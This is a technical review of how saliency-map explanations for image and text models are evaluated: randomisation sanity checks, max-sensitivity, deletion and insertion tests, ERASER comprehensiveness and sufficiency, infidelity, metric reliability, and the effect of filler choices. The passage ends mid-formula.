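Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomisation tests and deletion tests rank methods differently. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. In this deletion test, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, but the randomisation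 test roughly reversed the order.

Noise is one cause. If the scores in a map are independent noise, the covariance σ_AB is zero on average and the second fraction in the SSIM formula becomes very small, so a map of pure noise gets an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so a gradient map can appear to respond strongly to randomisation only because it was already noisy.

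The cascade also destroys less than it seems to. Binder and colleagues write the half-randomised network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake in a photograph, the output can't depend on it, whatever g is. A faithful map must score the lake near zero both before and after randomisation, so the two maps must share some structure.

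Strong activations also tend to survive randomisation. If one group of units in φ is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the weights above them are random, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Skip connections, which pass a layer's input around it unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The saliency maps hardly changed, which was correct because the output had changed so little.

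The same reasoning weakens the case against gradient methods on text. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers above the encoder, so the pretrained encoder still determined which words had much influence on those layers. The maps may therefore overlap heavily and still be faithful. The result would be stronger evidence against the methods if Zafar and colleagues had also randomised the encoder, which they suggest as an extension.

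Binder and colleagues accept that randomising a model should change its saliency maps. They recommend the test as a pass-or-fail check but oppose using the size of the change to rank methods that pass. They add that deletion tests also have a weakness, because partly blurred images are unlike real ones, but that these tests are at least run on the trained model that people use.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise from gradient maps. As Binder and colleagues would predict, the gradient-based methods then did worse. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either noise explains a small part of the differences,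 or this averaging removes only some of the noise.

Their other version needs no similarity measure. It randomises the whole network and asks whether the map becomes more disordered. To measure disorder, it sorts the scores into the bins of a histogram, takes the share pᵢ of scores in each bin, and computes the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The result is the relative increase, where e is the original map and ê the new one:

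(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

A rise from 2.0 to 2.5 would give 0.25. Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reversed the original finding. No method was best on all four combinations of dataset and network. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of relevance propagation ranked below random scores by small margins.

Randomisation changed the output of every method to some degree, including guided backpropagation, so all of them pass the check as Binder and colleagues would use it. These experiments covered only convolutional image models. The entropy version might be hard to use on short texts, because a histogram of 20 token scores gives a much rougher estimate than one of tens of thousands of pixel scores.

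### Repeats on vision transformers

Researchers who propose new saliency methods now often include a randomisation test, and some have run it on vision transformers. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomises the attention blocks of a 12-block model from the top down and shows that the maps degrade. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) measures the same effect with a rank correlation and a Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves. The rank correlation fell more steeply when the final classification layer was randomised.

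In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which introduces a vision transformer that produces its own saliency maps, different similarity measures give contradictory results. After full randomisation of the model's weights, the cosine similarity between old and new maps was still 0.963, which would suggest that the maps don't depend on the weights. But the rank correlation between their patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

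Cosine similarity is misleading here because the scores are never negative. Two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and flatter maps come closer to 1. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found near-zero values on text only because their token scores could be negative. If they had used the L2 norm over embedding dimensions, as Zafar and colleagues did, the cosine similarity would have stayed well above zero even for unrelated maps.

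SSIM and rank correlation can also disagree in the opposite direction from the Inception experiments. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of VGG16, a convolutional network, and tests SplitLRP, a form of relevance propagation. Rank correlation stayed at about 1.00 and HOG at 0.99, while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. A map's contrast can change while its pixels keep their order, and rank correlation doesn't measure that change.

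*Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM because Binder and colleagues objected to it, and uses HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values instead. Taking absolute values still discards the sign, which Binder and colleagues want to keep. The output of its fully randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on which superpixels were visible, so LIME gave every superpixel the same score. Correlation is undefined for a constant map, so the paper sets the similarity to 0 by convention.

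### Small changes to the input

The opposite demand is that a map should hold still when the input changes trivially. Yeh and colleagues measure this with max-sensitivity. If Φ(f, x) is the map for model f and input x, and r is a small distance, then

SENS(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

It is the largest change in the map that a perturbation of size r or less can cause. Lower values are better. In practice, researchers try random perturbations and report the largest change they find, so the estimate may be too low but never too high.

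A constant map has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible value. The model itself can also be sensitive near an input, and a faithful map should then change. Yeh and colleagues therefore look for ways to lower max-sensitivity without raising infidelity. SmoothGrad often achieved this. On ImageNet, it cut the max-sensitivity of integrated gradients from 0.93 to 0.48 and that of guided backpropagation from 1.09 to 0.41, and infidelity stayed the same or fell slightly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it left the gradient's max-sensitivity at 1.15.

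Sarpong and Commey interpret this as a tension between describing the model at the exact input and describing its average behaviour nearby. In their view, stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed. SmoothGrad describes the average behaviour, which makes its maps steadier but less specific to the input.

Max-sensitivity also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score in a map by ten makes max-sensitivity ten times as large without changing the ranking of the pixels. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that methods produce scores in different ranges, so their sensitivities are hard to compare.

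On images, this perturbation is faint pixel noise, and the result is still an image. For BERT, Kokhlikyan and colleagues added the noise to the embeddings, changing each entry by up to 0.02. The slightly altered vector for "fantastic" belongs to no token, so no real sentence could produce it. A low max-sensitivity therefore shows that the map changes little when the embeddings are slightly altered, but not whether replacing "fantastic" with "terrific" would give a similar map. They also tried only five perturbations per input. The seven tokens of their example have 5,376 embedding entries, so five random directions may easily miss the one that changes the map most.

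Their figures also confirm that stability is separate from dependence on the model, since the maps were about as stable after randomisation as before. For integrated gradients on BERT, average max-sensitivity was 0.330 with the trained weights and 0.281 after they randomised almost the whole network. For the local version, it was 0.035 and 0.033. On Inception, the values for the two methods rose slightly, from 0.289 to 0.318 and from 0.262 to 0.295 respectively.

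A large change to the input should change the saliency map. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) tests this by shuffling the pixels of its test images. An edge detector would pass this test without using the model, so the test is informative only alongside one that randomises the model's weights.

### Replacing words and shrinking the model

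Ding and Koehn avoided artificial embeddings by replacing whole words. One of their pairs is "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because", both continued by "she". The replacements keep the gender of each noun, so they should not change how a language model predicts the pronoun. They gave each model a new final layer that predicts only the gender of the pronoun or, in other sentences, whether the verb is singular or plural. This keeps other influences on the choice of the next word from affecting the scores. They computed the Pearson correlation between the maps for the two versions of a sentence.

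The results depended on the architecture. They tested a transformer and two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a QRNN, which read a text one word after another. These are the correlations for the gender sentences in which the model predicted "she":

| Method | Transformer | LSTM | QRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.545 | 0.447 | 0.566 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.775 | 0.560 | 0.184 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.542 | 0.735 | 0.499 |

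SmoothGrad gave the steadiest maps on the transformer and by far the least steady on the QRNN. Ding and Koehn contrast this with the results of Yeh and colleagues, where smoothing generally made image maps more stable, but only the QRNN result differs from theirs. The two tests also change the input in different ways. Yeh and colleagues use max-sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes under small perturbations. SmoothGrad averages over small random perturbations, so it is almost certain to do well on that measure. Ding and Koehn replace words, such as "nun" with "woman", which moves the embedding to a different token.

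The drawback of replacing words is that someone has to guarantee the change is trivial. Ding and Koehn could do this only for sentences built from templates, and left natural text out of this test. Even with templates, a model may associate "she" more strongly with "nun" than with "woman", and a faithful map would then give "nun" a higher score. This is less of a concern with faint pixel noise.

They also held the input fixed and changed the model. They used distillation, training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of each language model. The 16-layer transformer became a 4-layer one, while the recurrent networks lost one layer each. If the small model makes predictions in the same way as the large one, their maps should be similar. On natural sentences that test pronoun gender, again where the model made the expected prediction, the correlation between the two models' SmoothGrad maps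 was 0.688 for the transformer and 0.010 for the QRNN. With the plain gradient, the correlations were 0.289 and 0.147. Most correlations were lower than in the word-replacement test.

A low correlation here is hard to interpret, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. The same applies to the two trained classifiers of Zafar and colleagues, which agreed on most labels but whose integrated gradients maps had an average overlap of only 56 per cent, meaning they shared roughly 70 per cent of their top tokens. In a review that contains both "great" and "liked", one classifier may rely mainly on "great" and the other on "liked". Two networks that computed exactly the same function would have identical gradients, so the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients would pass automatically. These methods can fail the test only on models that differ somewhat, and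 nobody knows how much the maps of such models should differ.

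## Removing the parts that were marked important

Randomisation tests compare one saliency map with another, so they can't show whether the parts at the top of a map affect the output. A deletion test checks this directly. If a map gives "great" the highest score in a film review, then removing "great" should lower the classifier's output more than removing "is". The procedure is the same for images and text:

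1. Rank the parts of the input (pixels, patches or words) by their scores.
2. Remove the top few, usually by putting something in their place that is meant to carry no information.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
4. Repeat with more and more parts removed.
5. Plot the output against the share of the input removed, and take the area under or above the curve.

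### Deletion tests for images

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, took a test that flipped single pixels in binary images and extended it to colour photographs. They overwrote squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, an order they call "most relevant first" because it starts with the highest-scored square. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k squares and f is the class score, their measure is the average fall over L steps:

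(1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

A larger fall means a better map. They stopped after 100 squares, about 16 per cent of the image, because they cared only about how a map orders the relevant regions. Each run used ten draws of random colours, so one map needed about 1,000 passes through the network. Two configurations with 5,040 images each took 36 hours on a workstation.

Relevance propagation produced the largest fall on all three datasets. On one of them, gradient maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues point out that a gradient describes a specific small change to the image, while their test destroys whole regions.

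Researchers also run the test in reverse, removing the least relevant parts first. The output should then stay high for as long as possible, so a smaller average fall is better. The difference between the two averages is the area between the curves. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows why the second curve is worth computing. When the most relevant pixels were removed first on ResNet-50, the average fall was 0.628 for Grad-CAM and 0.709 for integrated gradients, but removing pixels in random order already gave 0.599, presumably because removing almost any pixels ruins the output. The area between the curves was 0.008 for random order, 0.424 for Grad-CAM and 0.377 for integrated gradients, which clearly separates both methods from chance and puts Grad-CAM ahead.

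*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion sets pixels to zero, highest-scored first, until the whole image is black, and takes the area under the curve of the class probability, so a low value is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high value is better.

These two scores can rank the same method very differently. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compared 11 methods on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Guided integrated gradients had the best deletion score (0.038) but came seventh on insertion.

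*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes this to where each test starts. Deletion starts from the intact image, so a sharp map that puts a few decisive patches first does well. Insertion starts from an almost empty image, where a map that spreads its high scores more widely restores useful secondary information sooner. Grad-CAM's coarse maps fit this explanation. *Making Sense of Dependence* recommends deletion because its altered images stay closer to the original, though only in the early steps.

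### The same test on text

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two scores for a set of selected words r. If m(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the text x, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness should be high, since the model should lose confidence without the important words. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, since those words alone should preserve the prediction. It is negative when the model is more confident with only those words than with the full text. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the words that LIME ranked highest had an average sufficiency of −0.079.

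Both formulas need a definite set of words, but a saliency map gives every word a score. *ERASER* either takes as many top-scoring words as annotators marked on average in that dataset, or averages the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues use percentages because their texts differ so much in length, and they credit Samek and colleagues with the idea of removing parts in rank order.

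The image and text scores are nearly the same calculation:

| Name | What the test removes | What it reports | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | top regions | average fall | high |
| Deletion | top pixels | area under the curve | low |
| Comprehensiveness | top tokens | average fall | high |
| Least relevant first | bottom regions | average fall | low |
| Insertion | all but the top pixels | area under the curve | high |
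| Sufficiency | all but the top tokens | average fall | low |

The average fall is the original output minus the average height of the curve. Every saliency method starts from the same original output on a given input, so both measures rank the methods in the same order if the steps are the same. Keeping the top k of n parts is the same as removing the bottom n − k, so an insertion curve is a least-relevant-first curve read backwards, as long as the insertion test starts from the same filler that the removal test uses. Li and colleagues call the two pairs of image scores equivalent, but the equivalence doesn't hold for Petsiuk and colleagues' tests, which use blurring for insertion and blacking out for deletion.

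A larger practical difference is how much of the input each test removes. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that image studies usually go through all the pixels, but that some stop at 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent. Sufficiency keeps between 1 and 50 per cent of the tokens, so it removes the lowest-ranked 50 to 99 per cent. A least-relevant-first test that stops at 10 per cent never reaches that range, so a map can do well on one test and badly on the other without contradiction.

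### A worked example

Take the seven-word review "The movie is great. I liked it" and a photograph of a cat, divided into a grid of 14 by 14 patches. Suppose a saliency map ranks the words "great", "liked", "movie", "it", and then the rest. With invented probabilities, and with the number of removed parts rounded up, the test might go as follows:

| Share removed | Words removed | Probability of "positive" | Patches removed | Probability of "tiger cat" |
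|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.90 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.55 | 40 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 98 | 0.05 |

The average fall is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.45)/5 = 0.20 for the review and 0.46 for the photograph. The photograph's average uses five different measurements, but the review's counts one measurement three times, because the three smallest fractions all remove only "great". That measurement is also the least informative, because "liked" still indicates the sentiment. Swapping "movie" and "it" in the ranking would not change the average, because the test never removes exactly three words.

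Rounding also affects the score. If the number of words is rounded down, the same fractions remove 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3 words. With a probability of 0.53 after three words are removed, comprehensiveness drops from 0.20 to 0.09. In the photograph, rounding down changes each count by at most one patch. The averaging rule affects the score for both text and images. The formula in *ERASER* counts the unaltered input as a sixth value with a fall of zero, which lowers the score from 0.20 to 0.17.

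The two scores also have different maximums. Without useful evidence, a two-class model's probability may end up near 0.5, so the review's score can hardly exceed 0.45. The probability from a classifier with 1,000 classes can fall almost to zero, so its score can be higher.

The same ranking looks different when measured by sufficiency. Suppose the probability is 0.85 with "great" alone, 0.96 with "great" and "liked", and 0.95 with the top four words. Sufficiency is then (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 + 0)/5 = 0.06. This is close to ideal because one of the two redundant words is enough to support the prediction.

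### How length affects the score

Inputs in *ERASER* average 16 tokens in a dataset of sentence pairs and 4,761 tokens in a dataset of medical trial reports. One per cent of the average input is less than one token for the sentence pairs and about 48 tokens for the reports.

Even random rankings get different scores on texts of different lengths. DeYoung and colleagues used BERT on five of the datasets. Random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.081 and 0.072 on the two datasets with the shortest inputs (16 and 28 tokens on average), and between 0.029 and 0.058 on the other three (303 to 774 tokens). A comprehensiveness of 0.08 would be better than chance on the longer texts but about the same as chance on the shorter ones. The datasets also differ in task and model accuracy, so length may explain only part of the difference. Comparing a method with random rankings on the same dataset avoids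 the problem.

Image scores also vary with image size. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE's insertion score fell from 0.978 on MNIST to 0.61 on CIFAR-10 and 0.50 on ImageNet. The survey attributes this to the number of pixels that must be restored before the classifier recognises the image. RISE's deletion scores on the same datasets were 0.120, 0.124 and 0.044. For deletion, the number of classes may matter more than image size, since guessing gives a probability of 0.1 on the first two datasets and 0.001 on ImageNet.

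### Random perturbations in place of a ranking

Deletion tests use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, also uses their size. If I is a random change to the input x, and Φ is the saliency map, infidelity is the average over many such changes of

(I · Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The product I · Φ is the fall in the output predicted from the map, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. When the perturbation removes whole parts and each score is a contribution, as with integrated gradients, the predicted fall is the sum of the removed parts' scores.

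In the review, suppose the perturbation removes "great", "liked" or both, with equal probability, and the model's output falls by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40 respectively. Scores of 0.05 for each word match the single removals exactly but predict a fall of only 0.10 when both words are removed, so the infidelity is 0.3²/3 = 0.03. The best possible scores are 0.15 each, with an infidelity of 0.01. No map can reach zero, because a sum of separate scores can't represent the redundancy between the words. Multiplying all the scores by ten would make the infidelity much worse but leave the deletion test's result unchanged, because that test doesn't penalize the size of the scores.

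The amount of computation needed to measure infidelity depends on input size because each perturbation requires another pass through the model. Seven words have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, so a researcher can test them all. A grid of 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ subsets, which is too many to test, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the average from a random sample. The sampling error doesn't automatically grow with the number of subsets, but if each perturbation removes only one small region, a few dozen samples will leave most of a large image untested. Yeh and colleagues remove whole squares from images, partly to reduce the number of possibilities and partly because removing scattered pixels takes away little information.

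The choice of perturbation also determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that for very small changes to one input value at a time, the gradient has the lowest possible infidelity. For a certain distribution of removed subsets, the best map consists of Shapley values, which average a part's effect over different combinations of the other parts. Their own map, optimised for square removal, scored 0.04 on ImageNet, compared with 0.24 for integrated gradients, but they note that this was to be expected. Infidelity measures how well a map predicts the effect of one kind of change, so researchers have to justify their choice of change before using infidelity to rank methods.

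### Checking the image metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, adapted checks from psychology, where a test is unreliable if the result depends on who administers it. They treated each image as an examiner and checked whether different images ranked the saliency methods in the same order. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

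where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between rankings and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random.

One study compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using one convolutional network. Two deletion tests removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one starting with the highest-scored pixels and the other with the lowest-scored. A third metric correlated each pixel's score with the drop in the network's output when only that pixel was removed. The study left out ROAR, which retrains the model after removing pixels, because ROAR can't evaluate an individual saliency map.

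The highest α was 0.48, when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector. For the single-pixel correlation, α was never above 0.18. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The averages over all 10,000 images were still very precise, so the metric can identify the method with the best average on this dataset. But that method may well do worse than the others on an individual image.

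The metrics also disagreed with one another. Removing the least relevant pixels first roughly reversed the ranking obtained by removing the most relevant first, and the edge detector came out among the best. Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information. When a method gives signed scores, the most negative pixels are removed first, and on confidently classified images this lowered the output more than random removal did.

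Across images, the two deletion scores were positively correlated for all four saliency methods, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.77. A good map should score high on one and low on the other, so a positive correlation means that maps tended to do well on one where they did badly on the other. A likely cause is that the model's output is fragile on some images, whichever pixels the test removes. Frog images fit this pattern, with better scores than other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first and worse scores when the least relevant were removed first. If fragility is the cause, the metrics partly measure a property of the image that is unrelated to the map.

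Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from one model and advise others to repeat the checks on their own data. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) adopts α for this purpose, and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) changes the classifier's training to raise α.

### Checking the text metrics

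Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, started from a similar disagreement. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", one metric ranked LIME best of four methods and another ranked it worst. They then compared six metrics on diagnosticity, their term for how often a metric gives a real saliency map a better score than a random one. They used 8,000 pairs of maps for each combination of three datasets and two models. They also counted how many times each metric had to run the model.

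| Metric | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | fall without the top tokens | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | fall with only the top tokens | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | correlation of scores with the output as tokens are added | 73% | 75% | 87 |
| Correlation | correlation of scores with the effect of removing single tokens | 67% | 71% | 87 |
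| Fraction to flip | share of tokens to remove before the label changes | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Top-token flip | whether removing the top token changes the label | 8% | 10% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they have the highest diagnosticity and take little computation. Both need at most five model runs, while the two correlation metrics need more runs as the text gets longer, reaching 193 for an average IMDB film review. The top-token flip has a very low value mostly because ties count as failures. Removing one word seldom changes the label, so the real and the random map usually get the same score.

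Even comprehensiveness did not score the real map as better in about a quarter of the pairs. The comparison is also somewhat biased towards the removal metrics. Two of the six versions of saliency methods that supplied the real maps, LIME and word omission, compute their scores by removing words, so a metric that also removes words is likely to score their maps well.

Chan and colleagues required much less of a metric than Tomsett and colleagues did. A metric that always ranked LIME and integrated gradients above random scores, but ordered those two by coin toss, would have a diagnosticity of 100 per cent and an α of about zero for the two methods. It could help someone reject a useless method but not choose between two reasonable ones. Chan and colleagues did not test whether comprehensiveness ranks methods consistently from one review to the next, so their recommendation doesn't show that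 text metrics are more reliable than image metrics.

A high α is not enough either, because a metric that ranked the edge detector first on every image would be perfectly consistent but wrong. The two checks are complementary, and researchers can apply both to image or text inputs.

### Does the sign match the effect?

A positive score usually suggests that a word supports the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) check this for the token with the largest absolute score in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They remove the token and record a violation if its effect on the prediction is the opposite of what the sign suggests. For example, if "great" has a score of +0.6 but removing it raises the probability of "positive", the map fails on that review.

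None of the nine methods tested on nine datasets was free of violations. Raw attention weights failed on 31 per cent of the inputs from Yelp, a set of customer reviews, and on 28 per cent of those from AG News. Multiplying the weights by their gradients cut these rates to 2 and 3 per cent. Part of the problem is that attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark a word as evidence against the prediction. But multiplying by the absolute value of the gradient, which keeps every score positive, still lowered the rates to 15 and 7 per cent, presumably because it moved a more relevant token to the top.

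Comprehensiveness and sufficiency barely detected these errors. Their scores were distributed almost identically for maps with many violations and maps with few. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tokens hides a mistake at the very top of the ranking.

The sign test checks one token and ignores the size of the effect. If "liked" makes "great" redundant, removing "great" may change the output by a tiny amount in either direction, and a rise of 0.001 counts as much as a rise of 0.5. The test is also unfair for scores that don't indicate direction, such as the L2 norm of a gradient. For those scores, a violation is an error only if the reader takes a high score to mean that the token supports the output.

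### Deletion tests for generated text

A deletion test needs a single number to track. Petsiuk and colleagues already allowed this to be a captioning model's probability for the next word. For a longer answer, researchers can hold the text y fixed, remove the tokens S from the prompt x, and measure the fall in its log-probability:

log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without S)

This takes one run of the model per altered prompt, because the model can process the whole fixed answer at once. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and removing "black" lowers the probability of "noir" from 0.9 to 0.05 but leaves the probabilities of the other words unchanged. The log-probability of the answer then falls by ln(0.9/0.05) = 2.89.

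Unlike a probability, a log-probability has no lower limit. If a further removal takes "noir" from 0.05 to 0.001, its log-probability falls by another 3.91, although the model was already unlikely to produce the word. Late removals can therefore dominate an average over several fractions. The length of the answer also matters. A removal that makes each of 100 tokens 3 per cent less likely lowers the total log-probability by 3.05, more than the loss of "black" does. Dividing by the number of tokens makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it dilutes the effect on a single decisive word.

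Holding the answer fixed also hides part of the prompt's influence. Once a summary has mentioned a name, the model can predict later mentions from the summary itself, so removing the name from the source mainly affects the first mention. The alternative is to generate a new answer and compare it with the original, as the study of the black-box method ESCI does. The gap the study reports amounts to the distance between the two deletion curves at a single point.

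Some methods have a built-in advantage in deletion tests. The log ratio that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses as a score is exactly the drop that a one-token deletion test measures. Nguyen's integrated gradients lack this advantage but still beat random rankings in his deletion test. Like the comparison by Chan and colleagues, this result shows that the rankings contain information about the model, but not that they are better than another method's.

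## What to put in place of a removed pixel or word

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a deletion test has to replace the removed pixels with a filler, such as a black square. Tests on text also need fillers, and the usual ones include mask tokens and vectors of zeros. The model's output can then fall because the model has lost information it relied on, or because the altered input is so unlike the training data that the model responds erratically. Researchers call this mismatch with the training data "distribution shift".

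In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that rates a sentence from a film review, "It's also, clearly, great fun.", as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the comma before "great" with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, but replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. The comma carries hardly any sentiment, so most of the drop to 0.890 probably comes from the padding token, though a deletion test would attribute it to the comma.

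Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a single trained model, the change in tokens clearly caused the fall in output. Asking how the model would have reacted had it seen such gaps in training means asking about a different model, trained on different data. They object to unfamiliar input for a different reason. The model's output on such input depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect.

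Suppose a BERT model is trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. One training run might happen to produce a model that gives this token a 0.9 probability of "positive", and another run a model that gives it 0.2. If both models give a word a 0.95 probability of "positive", the word's importance, measured as the drop in probability when it is masked, is 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second.

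### Fillers for images

A black square adds sharp edges and a dark area that may itself resemble an object. A square in the average colour of the dataset has less contrast but still has edges and lacks texture. Random noise adds a fine texture that photographs rarely have. Blurring adds little but keeps the colours and coarse shapes, so the model may still recognise the content. Inpainting, which predicts the missing region from its surroundings, avoids most of these artefacts but can restore what the test removed. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also attributes part of the fall in tests that remove scattered pixels to the pixels' isolation rather than their content.

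A plain filler is not necessarily neutral for the model. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested a ResNet-50 on images made entirely of filler, and it confidently predicted a class for most fillers. A filler may also hide little of the image. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that painting each superpixel in its own average colour hid less from the model than painting them all in one colour, whichever colour that was. The difference grew with the number of superpixels, because smaller superpixels are nearly uniform to begin with.

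Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, removed superpixels in random order and recorded the probability of the original class. This probability stayed highest when a diffusion model, a type of image generator, filled the gaps. It fell steeply when the gaps contained pieces of other training photographs, which looked natural on their own but did not match the rest of the image.

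The training procedure mattered too. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, one of which had been trained with heavily altered images. That network still recognised objects when flat patches covered much of the picture. A person therefore can't tell from a filler's appearance how unusual it is for a particular model.

A good filler removes information without making the image unlike those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues estimated the first property from the fall in the logits, and the second from the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Among 11 common fillers, those that removed more information also produced images less like the training images. Their alternative is an artificial image, optimised until the activations before the network's last layer are close to zero. It did better on the two measures combined,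 but partly by construction, since the last layer receives almost no input when those activations are near zero.

The same measurements help explain why insertion and deletion disagree. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it. With ResNet-50, insertion ranked saliency methods more consistently across fillers than deletion did, but Picard and colleagues think it mainly rewards maps that quickly make the image recognisable again.

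### Fillers for text

| Filler | What it preserves | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the token | only real words remain | length, positions and often grammar |
| Mask token | length and positions | adds a token that ordinary fine-tuning never uses |
| Unknown token | length and positions | suggests that a rare word stood there |
| Zero vector | length and positions | adds an embedding that belongs to no token |
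| Switching off attention | positions of the other tokens | the other tokens divide their attention among fewer tokens |

Deleting a word can also give the sentence a new meaning. Without "not", the sentence "The movie is not great" is still fluent, but it now praises the film. Replacing "not" with a mask token leaves the missing word unspecified.

Hase and colleagues compared these options, except for the unknown token, on BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model. They trained ten copies of each on SST-2 and ten on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens for every filler, so any difference in accuracy came from the filler. Mask tokens and switching off attention lowered accuracy least. On SST-2, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's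 by up to 4.72 points more than switching off attention did. Kim and colleagues had left the mask token out of their experiments because they expected it to be obviously unsuitable for a fine-tuned classifier.

Choosing the filler that lowers accuracy least makes sense if all fillers remove the same information. This is roughly true for text, since each of these options hides the word completely, but not for images. An image filler such as a superpixel's own average colour could be chosen simply because it hides so little. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents as both image and text, applies the rule to both, which is easier to defend for text than for images. It tries combinations of image and text fillers, averages each filler's results over the fillers it was paired with, and keeps the image filler and the text filler to which the model is least sensitive.

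### How the filler can decide which method wins

A linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, shows why a test can favour a method that uses the same baseline input. Replacing pixel i with the filler value x′ᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

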